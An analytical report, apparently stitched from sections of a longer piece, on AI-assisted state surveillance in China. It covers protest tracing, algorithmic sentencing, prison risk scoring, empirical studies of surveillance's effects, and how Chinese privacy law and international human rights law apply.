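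Both methods would also identify people who had nothing to do with the protest. Suppose 5,000 phones were in range that evening and 500 belonged to protesters. If police called every number, nine in ten calls would reach someone who wasn't protesting. If they kept only phones that stayed for an hour and whose owners didn't live or work nearby, they might be left with 400 protesters and 400 others. Tsui pointed out that such errors matter little if police want to intimidate people rather than convict them.

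There is less evidence that police used facial recognition. A man called Wang, who had taken off his mask at one point, said police told him that software had identified him. This may be true, but police had a reason to exaggerate what they could do. A woman who had kept her phone in airplane mode told Gan and Xiong that police had not contacted her by Thursday. That fits with police relying mainly on phones, though this is only one case.

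Police also used informants and seized phones. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who helped more than 20 protesters, told Yang that getting access to phones was the police's priority. Friends saw protesters' Telegram accounts become active while the protesters were in custody, according to Space War's *China police deploy high-tech tools to crush protests*. One unlocked phone could reveal a whole chat group, including people who had left their own phones at home.

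Most of the people police traced seem to have received only a warning or had to pledge not to protest again, but others were detained or imprisoned. Beijing police held Cao Zhixin, an editor, and five friends for 24 hours on 30 November. Her friends began to disappear from 18 December, according to Global Voices' *Anti-zero-COVID white paper protesters face forced disappearance in China* (2023). Cao recorded a video about them, which came out after police had arrested her too. *China's 'White Paper' Protests* (Richardson, 2025) reports more than 100 known arrests, but the real total is unknown. Chen Pinlin, who had filmed the protests, was sentenced to more than three years in prison.

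### The 206 System in court

In 2017 the party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission told Shanghai to develop software for criminal cases. The 206 System, built by the Chinese AI company iFlyTek, went into use in 2019 and combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. One part checks that a case file contains every required piece of evidence. This check can't detect whether a confession was forced, so a Shanghai police officer was wrong to say in 2019 that it made creating false evidence impossible.

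The system also advises on whether to detain a suspect and how long the sentence should be. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) studies it using data from Shanghai's prosecutors. The system learned from past verdicts and uses more than 50 variables. These include details of the alleged crime, but also the suspect's job, assets and credit history, and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. A migrant worker with no savings might therefore look riskier than an office worker accused of the same theft.

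Prosecutors may also show the system's sentencing predictions to defendants in plea negotiations, which are now part of 87 percent of China's criminal cases. For example, a prosecutor might say that the system predicts three to five years, and offer to recommend three in return for a guilty plea. The defendant has no way to check the prediction. Shanghai prosecutors tell the defence the system's final recommendation, but not what data or model it used or how accurate it is. Defence lawyers often don't even know that prosecutors are using the system.

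Wu and Lin found that cases took 23 percent less time with the 206 System. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help, compared with 65.6 percent of the others. These results don't show that the sentences were fairer. Judges can use the system too, so they may agree with prosecutors simply because both have seen the same number. Prosecutors may also have used it more in simple cases.

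Prosecutors who saw the system's recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts of a case justified doing so, and they could blame the software if the sentence turned out to be wrong. In *Access to technology, access to justice*, a longer study of the system, Wu and Lin (2025) argue that careful procedures can reduce these risks. Examples include requiring judges to form an opinion before they see the recommendation and giving the defence access to the same tools.

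Newer software in Shanghai makes it harder for prosecutors to disagree with its recommendations. Prosecutors there began training language models on legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. In two published examples, a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model must give reasons and send an approval form to a superior. This applies when the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor doesn't want to prosecute, or when the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation.

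In neighbouring Jiangsu, the high court's platform compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. The warning could expose a judge who had taken a bribe, but it could also deter a judge from departing from the prediction because of something unusual about the case. If judges follow the predictions and their verdicts then train the next version, sentences will become more consistent whether or not they were right.

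### Risk profiles in prison

State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in August 2023. A 2019 upgrade at Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile inmates, was designed to track prisoners around the clock and write a daily report on each one. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, facial recognition at roll call flagged prisoners who supposedly looked angry, and a psychologist then intervened. Talking to a psychologist may help, but software is bad at reading anger from faces, and prisoners have a strong incentive to hide their feelings from it.

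Other systems are meant to predict behaviour. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to link prisoners' characteristics, communications, family backgrounds and risk reports, and to suggest how to control the prisoners. The vendor Tipsoft advertises scores for how dangerous and "vicious" prisoners are and how hard they will be to reform. Ryan and colleagues, who describe these products, cite no tests of the scores' accuracy.

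Such a score can also seem accurate because officers watch prisoners labelled high-risk more closely. Suppose two prisoners each break ten minor rules a year, but only one is labelled high-risk. If officers notice 60 percent of violations by high-risk prisoners and 20 percent of those by ordinary prisoners, the high-risk prisoner will have six violations on file and the other will have two, although they behaved identically.

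### Why officials over-report and obey

An official who receives an alert usually risks more by ignoring it than by following it up. Let *c* be the cost to the official of a follow-up, and *C* the cost of ignoring an alert that turns out to be right. Following up is the safer choice for the official whenever the probability *p* that the alert is right satisfies

*p* > *c*/*C*

If a follow-up takes an afternoon and a missed threat could end the official's career, *C* might be 1,000 times *c*. The official should then follow up, under the formula, even if the alert has only a 0.2 percent chance of being right. The formula doesn't include the harm to the person being investigated.

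During the pandemic, local officials risked punishment if they seemed to be "lying flat", meaning doing too little, and Thornton found that many places imposed excessively strict controls.

Scoring officials on completed tasks can also encourage them to pad their reports. Suppose that a grid worker has to file five reports a day but sees only two real problems. She has to pad the other three to meet the target, so 60 percent of what she sends to the command centre is worthless. In December 2023 the party's cyberspace commission told agencies to stop building compulsory check-ins and points rankings into their work apps, so the central authorities evidently considered such targets a problem. There is little direct evidence, however, of how the targets affect reports about people under political suspicion.

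The pressure was far greater in Xinjiang. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and the IJOP later flagged many supposed abnormalities for officials to investigate. One official described colleagues working until "their eyes are so tired and reddened", according to Human Rights Watch. Falling short could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal as part of the same campaign. Some officials invented innocent explanations to complete their tasks, so the pressure could cause false reassurance as well as needless suspicion.

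Human review can correct a system's errors only if reviewers are free to disagree with it. Early versions of the IJOP wrongly classified some people as high-risk, but police had orders to follow it without question. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 alerts are correct. A careful reviewer who dismisses 90 percent of the false alerts, and one correct alert by mistake, passes on 99 false alerts and 9 correct ones. A reviewer who has to accept every alert passes on all 990 false ones, each recorded as checked by a person.

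## Measured effects on protest, crime and public attitudes

Individual cases, such as police tracing some of the 2022 protesters within a day, don't show whether surveillance reduces protest overall. Comparing places with more and less surveillance doesn't show this either, because authorities buy the most equipment where they expect trouble, which could make cameras look like a cause of unrest. The better studies therefore use events that changed surveillance for reasons unrelated to unrest, or changed unrest for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

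### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure how AI surveillance affects unrest. The team matched the suppliers in almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts from police and other security bodies. They took their data on unrest from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It listed 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. The team then counted contracts and events for each quarter in each prefecture, an administrative area between a province and a county.

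After a quarter with one standard deviation more unrest, a prefecture's security bodies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition, or roughly 0.7 contracts on top of an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

This made it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. The economists "cannot directly estimate the effect" on later unrest, as MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes them. They used the weather instead. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but police are unlikely to have bought software the year before because of it. A statistical program chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, also taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The team then asked whether weather favourable to unrest had less effect in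 prefectures that already had a lot of facial recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

where AI is everything the prefecture's security bodies had bought up to the previous quarter. With everything measured in standard deviations, *b* was about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one-unit improvement in "protest weather" therefore raised unrest by 0.92. With one unit more facial recognition, it raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect.

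Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest either. This makes it less likely that prefectures with more AI were calmer simply because they were richer or better run.

However, the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about zero to about half, and two of the four versions meet only the loosest usual standard for statistical significance. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, and the prediction depended on unrest elsewhere. The measure therefore partly captures national waves of protest, to which some prefectures may respond less for other reasons.

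The unrest counts are another weakness. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats, though the results were similar for all three. Two Chinese activists, Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, collected reports of more than 70,000 protests from social media between 2013 and 2016, so the news database misses most of them. Random omissions would do little harm, but if police forces with better software are also better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even when real unrest didn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone and that Radio Free Asia's counts are similar. The first point fits poorly with experiments by King, Pan and Roberts, in which censors were especially likely to remove posts about collective action.

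The paper does not conclude that China's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". The reduction of a quarter applies to the effect of favourable weather on unrest, not to all unrest, since people protest over unpaid wages in any weather.

Police forces that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs. This is some evidence against Pei's emphasis on manpower, though the hiring data don't cover informants or people posted outside dissidents' homes.

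### What the contracts did for companies

The same study followed companies after their first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, they had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. This is probably because police give suppliers money and access to large collections of face images, and suppliers can reuse what they learn from the images.

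Companies whose first contract came from a non-police body in a prefecture with similar unrest gained less. In one version of the analysis, which adjusts for company and contract size, this difference could be due to chance. The study also counts software registrations, a rough measure of innovation.

The companies became 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. The paper calls this a tripling, but the base was very low, as only about 1 percent of companies with such contracts exported at all. The team found 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies, so a few firms could have a large influence on the result. The finding still matters for the international trade in facial recognition because it suggests that local police budgets helped create some of the exporters.

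*AI-tocracy* describes a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases of surveillance technology, and those purchases both reduce unrest and improve the technology. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is much stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. The benefit to innovation may be limited to certain fields. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that authoritarian institutions hold back innovation in general but can help where progress depends on large datasets that the state collects.

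### More arrests, slower growth in welfare

Surveillance might also change how a government treats everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, assumes that a dictator can't tell who the determined opponents are because people hide their views. The safest policy is then to spend money on services for everyone, which gives moderate critics less reason to join a protest. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper than paying for those services.

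Xu tested this with the gradual introduction of Golden Shield. About 40 prefectures had finished its first phase, mainly population databases and identity checks, by 2005, while some 280 finished later. In the second phase, police installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves, which were completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared the change over time in the places that had the systems with the change in places that didn't:

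effect = (after − before, with system) − (after − before, without system)

For example, if security spending rose by 30 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

| Outcome | Phase | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
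| Local security spending | First | 4 to 12 percent higher |
| Known political prisoners | Second | About 0.1 more per county per year |
| Hospital beds | Second | About 2 percent fewer |
| Grain harvest | Second | About 5 percent smaller |
| Pupils in primary and middle schools | Second | No clear effect |

The extra arrests nearly doubled the average of 0.13 per county per year, but amounted to only about 65 a year across all 660 pilot areas. The prisoner data come from a US congressional commission's database, which includes only cases that became known abroad, so the true number is certainly higher.

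In the first phase, counties with the completed system also spent about 31 million yuan less on welfare than expected, and 29 million more on security. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than in other counties.

The evidence on arrests is fairly good. Past political arrests did not predict which places became pilots, and before 2012 arrest trends were almost the same in the last group of pilots as in the other counties. The result also holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang are excluded. The spending evidence is weaker. The data end in 2007, and the police ministry had given the 40 prefectures awards for their work on the project, so keen police forces there might have won bigger budgets anyway. Harvests are a particularly indirect measure of generosity. Places that were getting street cameras may also have been losing farmland to new buildings, and Xu's adjustments for land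 area and industry may not fully capture this.

The gap in arrests closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how well surveillance works. The study also covers an early period, when the systems were mostly searchable registers and ordinary cameras, so it provides little evidence about what AI adds.

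Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a mathematical model in which surveillance can discourage dissent by creating a climate of fear, but can also give citizens an opportunity to coordinate. If people know that the government is well informed, they can learn something from its decisions about how bad things are. There is no comparable test of this with Chinese data.

### Cameras and crime

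*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best causal evidence on how cameras affect crime in China, based on cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, so the team used the presence of existing camera manufacturers, which makes a city likely to install more cameras whatever its crime rate. Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks, and the difference was larger for crimes committed in public view.

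Local manufacturers also bring jobs and tax revenue, which might reduce crime without any cameras. But publicly visible crime fell more than other crime, which is some evidence against this explanation, because jobs should reduce burglary as well as street robbery. Research elsewhere also makes a moderate effect from cameras plausible. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and three colleagues reviewed 40 years of camera evaluations, mostly from Britain and the United States, and found that crime fell by about 13 percent on average, with the clearest results in car parks.

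Ma and colleagues estimate that using cameras to prevent crime cost about $6,373 per crime prevented, which they call highly cost-effective. That description seems right for a serious assault but not for a stolen bicycle. The estimate also can't include what people lose when police use the same cameras to stop petitioners.

Cameras may well have made Chinese cities safer, but the low national crime rate is poor evidence of how much. Officials often credit surveillance for the country's safety, and China reports about 0.46 homicides per 100,000 people, compared with a world average of 5.6. Police recorded about 28,000 homicide cases in 2000, 13,000 in 2010 and 7,000 in 2020, so most of the decline came before 2010, when there were far fewer cameras. An older and richer population probably explains much of the decline. Police also have reasons to leave minor crimes out of the statistics when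 their superiors set targets, although murders are harder to hide.

People may feel safer even if crime hardly changes. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 22,572 police camera contracts with surveys from 2016 and 2018. Residents felt slightly safer in cities that had spent more on cameras. The paper's summary gives a large effect, but its regression table implies that doubling spending per person would raise the feeling of safety by only about 0.014 points, or roughly 2 percent of a standard deviation.

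The benefit also appeared only among locals and migrants with close ties in the neighbourhood. On average, migrants from other parts of China felt no safer. The team tried to rule out reverse causation by using past protests to predict camera spending. This is questionable because protests might directly affect how safe people feel.

### What people say about surveillance

Surveys regularly find that people in China accept surveillance more readily than people in Western democracies. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed about 6,500 people online in four countries about facial recognition. In China, 67 percent accepted it, compared with 47 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* The sample was designed to resemble each country's internet users, so the results are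 less informative about elderly villagers.

Genia Kostka, who led that work, had found even higher support for social credit in 2018. About 80 percent of 2,209 respondents approved and 1 percent disapproved. Many were probably thinking of commercial schemes such as Sesame Credit, which offered rewards.

Public support depends on the kind of surveillance. The political scientists Zheng Su, Xu Xu and Xun Cao analysed Chinese answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in *What Explains Popular Support for Government Monitoring in China?* (2022). Cameras in public places had the most support, followed by monitoring of email and the internet. Collecting information about people without their knowledge had the least, so people were not simply approving of whatever the government did.

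Support for surveillance also depends on what people know about it. In a 2022 experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao, 750 students in three Chinese regions read different descriptions of social credit. Students who learned that the government could use it for repression supported it less. Reading that it helped keep social order did not raise support, perhaps because the students had often heard this before. Two survey experiments published in 2025, with more than 2,000 respondents, extended this result to cameras and phones. Support fell when people were aware that the state wanted to monitor everyone and repress particular targets, and it fell most for intrusive methods such as monitoring phone activity.

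These experiments suggest that part of the support comes from a lack of information. But they measure answers given minutes after participants read a text, so it is unclear how long the change lasts.

### What people hide

A Chinese respondent may also wonder who will see the answers. Researchers use list experiments to reduce this fear. One group gets a list of, say, three harmless statements, and another gets the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. With random assignment, the share who agree with the sensitive statement is

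share = average count with it − average count without it

If the averages are 2.4 and 1.8, about 60 percent agree, although nobody can tell which individuals do.

Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four list experiments in China for a 2019 paper and found support for the regime 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported a similar gap in 2024. More than 90 percent of their respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime.

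These studies concern the party rather than surveillance, but the gap could substantially change the results of surveys like Kostka's. If people in China overstated their acceptance of facial recognition by 25 points and Americans answered honestly, China's 67 percent would become 42 percent, slightly below the American figure. Nobody has shown that the gap is this large for facial recognition, and criticising cameras is surely less risky than criticising the party.

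List experiments can also overstate hidden opposition, because inattentive respondents tend to give low counts for longer lists. In 2021, Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex compared how often people in many countries skipped questions about their government. People in many autocracies did so no more often than people in democracies. This is some evidence that support is sincere, though a frightened person can choose the approved answer instead of skipping the question. Real support for the party and for surveillance is most likely substantial but lower than direct surveys suggest.

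People may also avoid political activity altogether. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital surveillance and surveillance by informants made students less willing to take part in civic activities. Informants also damaged trust between people and support for the regime, while digital surveillance was less likely to. This may help explain why the party likes digital surveillance, which can deter people without making them suspect their neighbours. But the students were stating intentions, and people often behave differently from how they say they will.

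Online censorship sometimes fails to intimidate people. In her book *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts compared Chinese social media users who had written almost identical posts, only some of which censors removed. Those who lost a post did not avoid the topic afterwards. Censorship can even lead people to more forbidden material. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, some users installed VPNs to regain access and then came across political content on other blocked sites, according to research that Karpa and colleagues summarise. Deleting a post is a mild penalty, however, and people might react very differently to a police visit.

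### Protests that never formed

All these studies compare some places or people with others, so they can miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose two prefectures would each have ten protests a year without surveillance. Stories about national camera networks frighten people in both, and protests fall to six in each. One prefecture then buys facial recognition, and its protests fall to five. A study that compares the two finds that surveillance prevented one protest, when it actually prevented nine across both prefectures.

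The comparison can also overstate the effect of surveillance. If organisers move a protest to a neighbouring prefecture with weaker surveillance, it appears as a prevented protest in one place and as additional unrest in the other, although the total is unchanged.

Repression also stops people from collecting the records that researchers need. Police detained Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu in June 2016, which ended their count of protests, and a court later sentenced Lu to four years in prison. Freedom House, an American advocacy group, began a similar count in 2022. It recorded 1,392 acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Surveillance has not stopped people from protesting, but the increase doesn't show that surveillance has little effect, because there might have been many more protests without it.

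Even a complete list of protests could not show whether surveillance reduces protest. A planned march may not happen because police visited the organiser, censors deleted the invitation, or the employer paid the overdue wages, and outsiders cannot tell which. The people who stayed at home know why they did, but telling a researcher would mean admitting to a stranger that they had thought about going.

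## What Chinese law and international human rights law require

China's privacy law is stricter with companies than with the police. A shop that scans customers' faces without asking them can be fined and sued. The same law covers the police, but they rarely need consent, can often keep their searches secret, and answer for violations mainly to other officials. Lee and Zhou (2025), in *FRT Regulation in China*, call this an "asymmetric regulatory model".

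### The Personal Information Protection Law

The law took effect in November 2021. The table compares its rules for companies and police, using the English text in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021).

| | Company | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually needed, and needed separately for faces, finances and location | Not needed for statutory duties |
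| Telling the person | Required, with few exceptions | Not required if it would impede their duties |
| Showing people their own data | Required on request | Not required if it would impede their duties |
| Worst penalty for the organisation | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue | An order to correct the violation |
| Who can impose it | Data protection regulators | A superior body or a data protection regulator |

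Regulators do fine companies under this law. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for violating it and two other laws.

The law also has real limits for the state. Article 34 restricts state bodies to what their statutory duties require, and Article 26 allows cameras in public places only for public security. Global Voices therefore overstates the case slightly in arguing that China's rules on AI place no restriction on state power. But the law doesn't define public security, and Lee and Zhou argue that officials can stretch the term almost without limit. In 2021, for example, the Supreme People's Court restricted facial recognition in hotels but made an exception for uses that other laws or regulations allow. Several local governments made hotels scan guests' faces anyway, with systems connected to the police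 database, to enforce real-name registration. (Shanghai's police told hotels in 2024 to stop forcing this on guests with valid identity cards.)

*Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) explains why a surveillance state would want a privacy law. Data theft and intrusive apps had angered many people, and the law lets national leaders present themselves as protectors against criminals, greedy companies and careless local governments. They do sometimes restrain local officials. In 2019, for example, an office of the national legislature found that local rules allowing traffic police to search drivers' phones were unlawful. Jia also describes "unreviewable exceptional zones" in the law, which leave room for the state's own surveillance.

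### The 2025 rules on faces and cameras

More detailed rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published them in English as *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). A company must offer another way to prove identity if one would work as well. It must keep face data on the device that collected it, unless the person separately agrees or another law provides otherwise, and it must register with regulators once it stores 100,000 people's faces. The measures do not apply to research or the training of algorithms.

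The rules also encourage companies to check identities through the national population database or the state's online identity service. This would reduce the number of companies that hold face data but make more companies dependent on the state's registers.

A 2023 draft of China's facial recognition rules would have banned using the technology to analyse ethnicity or religion, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Firms using facial recognition in China face new rules with some exceptions* (2023). The final version has no such ban. The draft made an exception for public security, so dropping the ban probably matters more for companies than for police.

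The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) took effect two months earlier, in April. They cover cameras in streets, stations, shopping centres, schools and other public places. China's State Council presented them as protecting privacy as well as public security, and they do protect people from hidden cameras by banning cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. Operators elsewhere must put up clear signs and record who views footage and why. They must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete it once it has served its purpose, but the regulations set no maximum period.

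Operators must also tell the police the location, number and type of their cameras, and how long they store footage. Beijing's Public Security Bureau gave operators of existing systems until 1 July 2025 to register, on paper or through a website on the national police ministry's domain. The ministry could therefore get the first real count of China's public cameras, though no such figure has been published. Officers can use the registrations to find out whom to ask for footage, although registering a camera doesn't connect it to the police network.

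The limits on police are much looser. The regulations let state bodies view footage when their duties require it and the law authorizes it, but don't require a court order. The police inspect camera systems, including their own, and senior officers deal with violations by junior ones. The regulations mention faces only in a rule about footage released to the public, so they don't restrict which recognition software police may run.

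### The online identity service

The online identity service, launched officially in July 2025 after a two-year pilot, protects people's details from companies but not from the state. Users prove their identity to the police ministry's app and receive a code of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details, according to Wang (2025), in *New measure to ensure online safety*. Websites that accept the code should not ask for additional details in readable form, Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* reports. This would reduce the damage when a company's database leaks. When the government published the final rules in May, the app had 16 million downloads and 6 million people, about half a percent of China's internet users, had applied for credentials, according to China Media Project.

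Caixin's *China Stresses Soon-to-Launch National Digital ID Will Be Voluntary* (2025) reports that officials stress the service is voluntary. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in a 2024 post, since deleted, that its real purpose was to control people's behaviour online. Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) argued that the draft rules violated international standards on free expression. CHRD's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* warns that authorities could shut a person out of every website at once by revoking one credential, whereas someone banned from one platform today can move to another.

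Revoking a credential would achieve little as long as websites keep accepting other forms of identification. There is no documented case of a revocation.

### What changed in 2026

CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* includes the amendments that took effect in January 2026. These mainly raise fines for companies and add a passage on AI, but they don't add limits on police surveillance.

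Since October, police have had broader powers to inspect companies that handle personal data. They can do this on site or remotely, and may try to break into a system to test its security, according to USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026). MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) notes that the inspections now explicitly cover algorithms. The inspections may well prevent some leaks, but the police who carry them out are themselves one of the country's biggest collectors of personal data.

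A draft cybercrime law, which the police ministry published in January, would go further. Banks, phone companies and platforms would have to recheck a user's identity if they saw abnormal activity on an account. Police could blacklist people from basic services, such as getting a new SIM card, and Human Rights Watch found no clear way for them to get off the list. Authorities could also stop offenders from leaving China for up to three years after their punishment. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that many of these powers already exist in other laws. In mid-February 2026, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* listed the draft as not yet enacted.

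### The professor and the wildlife park

In April 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park, which admitted pass holders by fingerprint. In October the park switched to facial recognition and told him he couldn't enter without registering his face. He refused and sued, partly to create a test case.

The park had photographed Guo without telling him that the picture was for facial recognition. In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to pay him 1,038 yuan and delete the photograph. A higher court upheld this in April 2021 and also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints, because it no longer used them. According to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021), the higher court stressed that leaked biometric data can lead to discrimination or put people in danger.

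The victory was narrow. The first court refused to declare the park's notices invalid, and the courts never examined whether the park could keep turning away visitors who withheld their face data, as the South China Morning Post reported. Guo called a verdict ordering only deletion "basically a waste of paper", according to Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*.

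He would have a stronger case today. Under Article 16 of the privacy law, a company can't refuse service to someone who withholds consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. The park had operated for months without face data. Article 69 also requires a company that has caused harm to prove it was not at fault.

### Why the police are harder to sue

Suppose that police had scanned Guo's face at a metro station instead. He would first have to find out about the scan, and police wouldn't have to tell him if that would impede their work. He could ask to see his data and try to sue if they refused, but they could give the same reason in court. Chinese courts hear cases against government agencies over specific decisions, such as a fine, but not over steps that police take in a criminal investigation under the Criminal Procedure Law. An alert that leads only to a phone call may also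 leave no written decision to challenge. Compensation is unlikely too, because the State Compensation Law covers wrongful detention, injury and lost property but not a loss of privacy by itself.

Judges are also not independent of the party, so they are very unlikely to rule against the police in politically sensitive cases. Prosecutors can bring public-interest cases against state bodies, and Jia describes a rise in such cases, but prosecutors decide which ones to bring. The officials in Zhengzhou who turned bank depositors' health codes red received only disciplinary punishment, as far as is known.

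Lao made the best-known challenge to official facial recognition through public argument rather than in court. In 2019 the body that runs Beijing's metro network announced a plan to scan passengers' faces and sort them for security checks. Lao objected that it had no authority to decide this without a public hearing, and that the plan treated every passenger as a potential criminal. Weibo suspended her account. Officials delayed the plan for about two years and then made it voluntary, with faster entry for passengers who registered their faces. Lee and Zhou count this as a failure, but the delay and the voluntary basis were real concessions, though it is unclear how much her criticism contributed to them.

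### Applying the international test

The UN human rights office set out the usual test for surveillance in *The Right to Privacy in the Digital Age* (2014). Published law must authorize the surveillance and be clear enough for people to know when it applies to them. The surveillance must be necessary for a legitimate aim, such as preventing violence, and its harm must be proportionate to its benefit. Someone independent must supervise it, and people whose rights it violates must have a remedy.

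The main treaty behind this test is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound as a full party. Human Rights Watch also relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it treats as reflecting customary law that binds every state. Lawyers disagree about how far the right to privacy is part of customary law. China has ratified treaties against racial discrimination and torture, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children's privacy.

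The table compares an ordinary camera system, in Shanghai's Putuo district, with Xinjiang's IJOP as it worked in 2017 and 2018. In 2024 Putuo's government published rules for its publicly funded cameras, which aim for coverage of the whole district, sharing across the whole network and constant availability. The district's police have also bought software that keeps a file on each person.

| Requirement | Putuo's cameras | IJOP |
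|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Partly met: published rules cover the cameras, but not what police software may look for | Not met: officers investigated lawful behaviour using unpublished criteria |
| Necessity | Plausible at stations and busy junctions, but not shown for the whole district | Not met: many triggers had no clear link to violence |
| Proportionality | Doubtful if footage feeds a lasting file on each resident | Not met: phone calls from abroad could contribute to a detention |
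| Independent oversight | Not met: police supervise themselves | Not met: no independent body could check it |
| Remedy | Weak: people can complain, mostly to the police | Not met: detainees had no right to a lawyer |

Putuo could pass most of the test if it set a fixed limit on storage, required a court order to track a named person and had an outside inspector. These changes wouldn't be enough for the IJOP, because much of its purpose was to investigate people for things they were allowed to do. Human Rights Watch concluded that many and perhaps all of the practices it documented there also appeared to break Chinese law.

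### The UN assessment of Xinjiang

On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang. Its staff had interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in detention facilities there. They also used official documents, satellite images and leaked files. They could not investigate freely in the region, and the 40 people were not a representative sample, but the interviews were consistent with the documents.

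The office found serious human rights violations, including undue restrictions on privacy and movement. It concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

In a long reply published alongside the assessment, China's government said that the findings were based on lies by anti-China forces and interfered in its internal affairs, and that its policies had ended terrorism in the region and protected people's rights. Officials have also said that Xinjiang's cameras resemble those used in other countries and don't target any ethnic group. That may be true of the cameras' locations, but it doesn't address the evidence about the IJOP, which flagged people for links to particular countries and for religious practice. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by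 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the assessment. The vote shows how much diplomatic support China had, but the council didn't examine whether the findings were correct.

### The Chinese government's defence

Chinese officials argue that surveillance makes people safer. Criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025, and Beijing Review calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. But a one-year fall doesn't show what caused it, and the magazine offers no comparison with places that use less AI. Better evidence suggests that cameras have reduced crime in Chinese cities. That evidence supports putting cameras in busy streets, but it doesn't show that the state needs to track petitioners.

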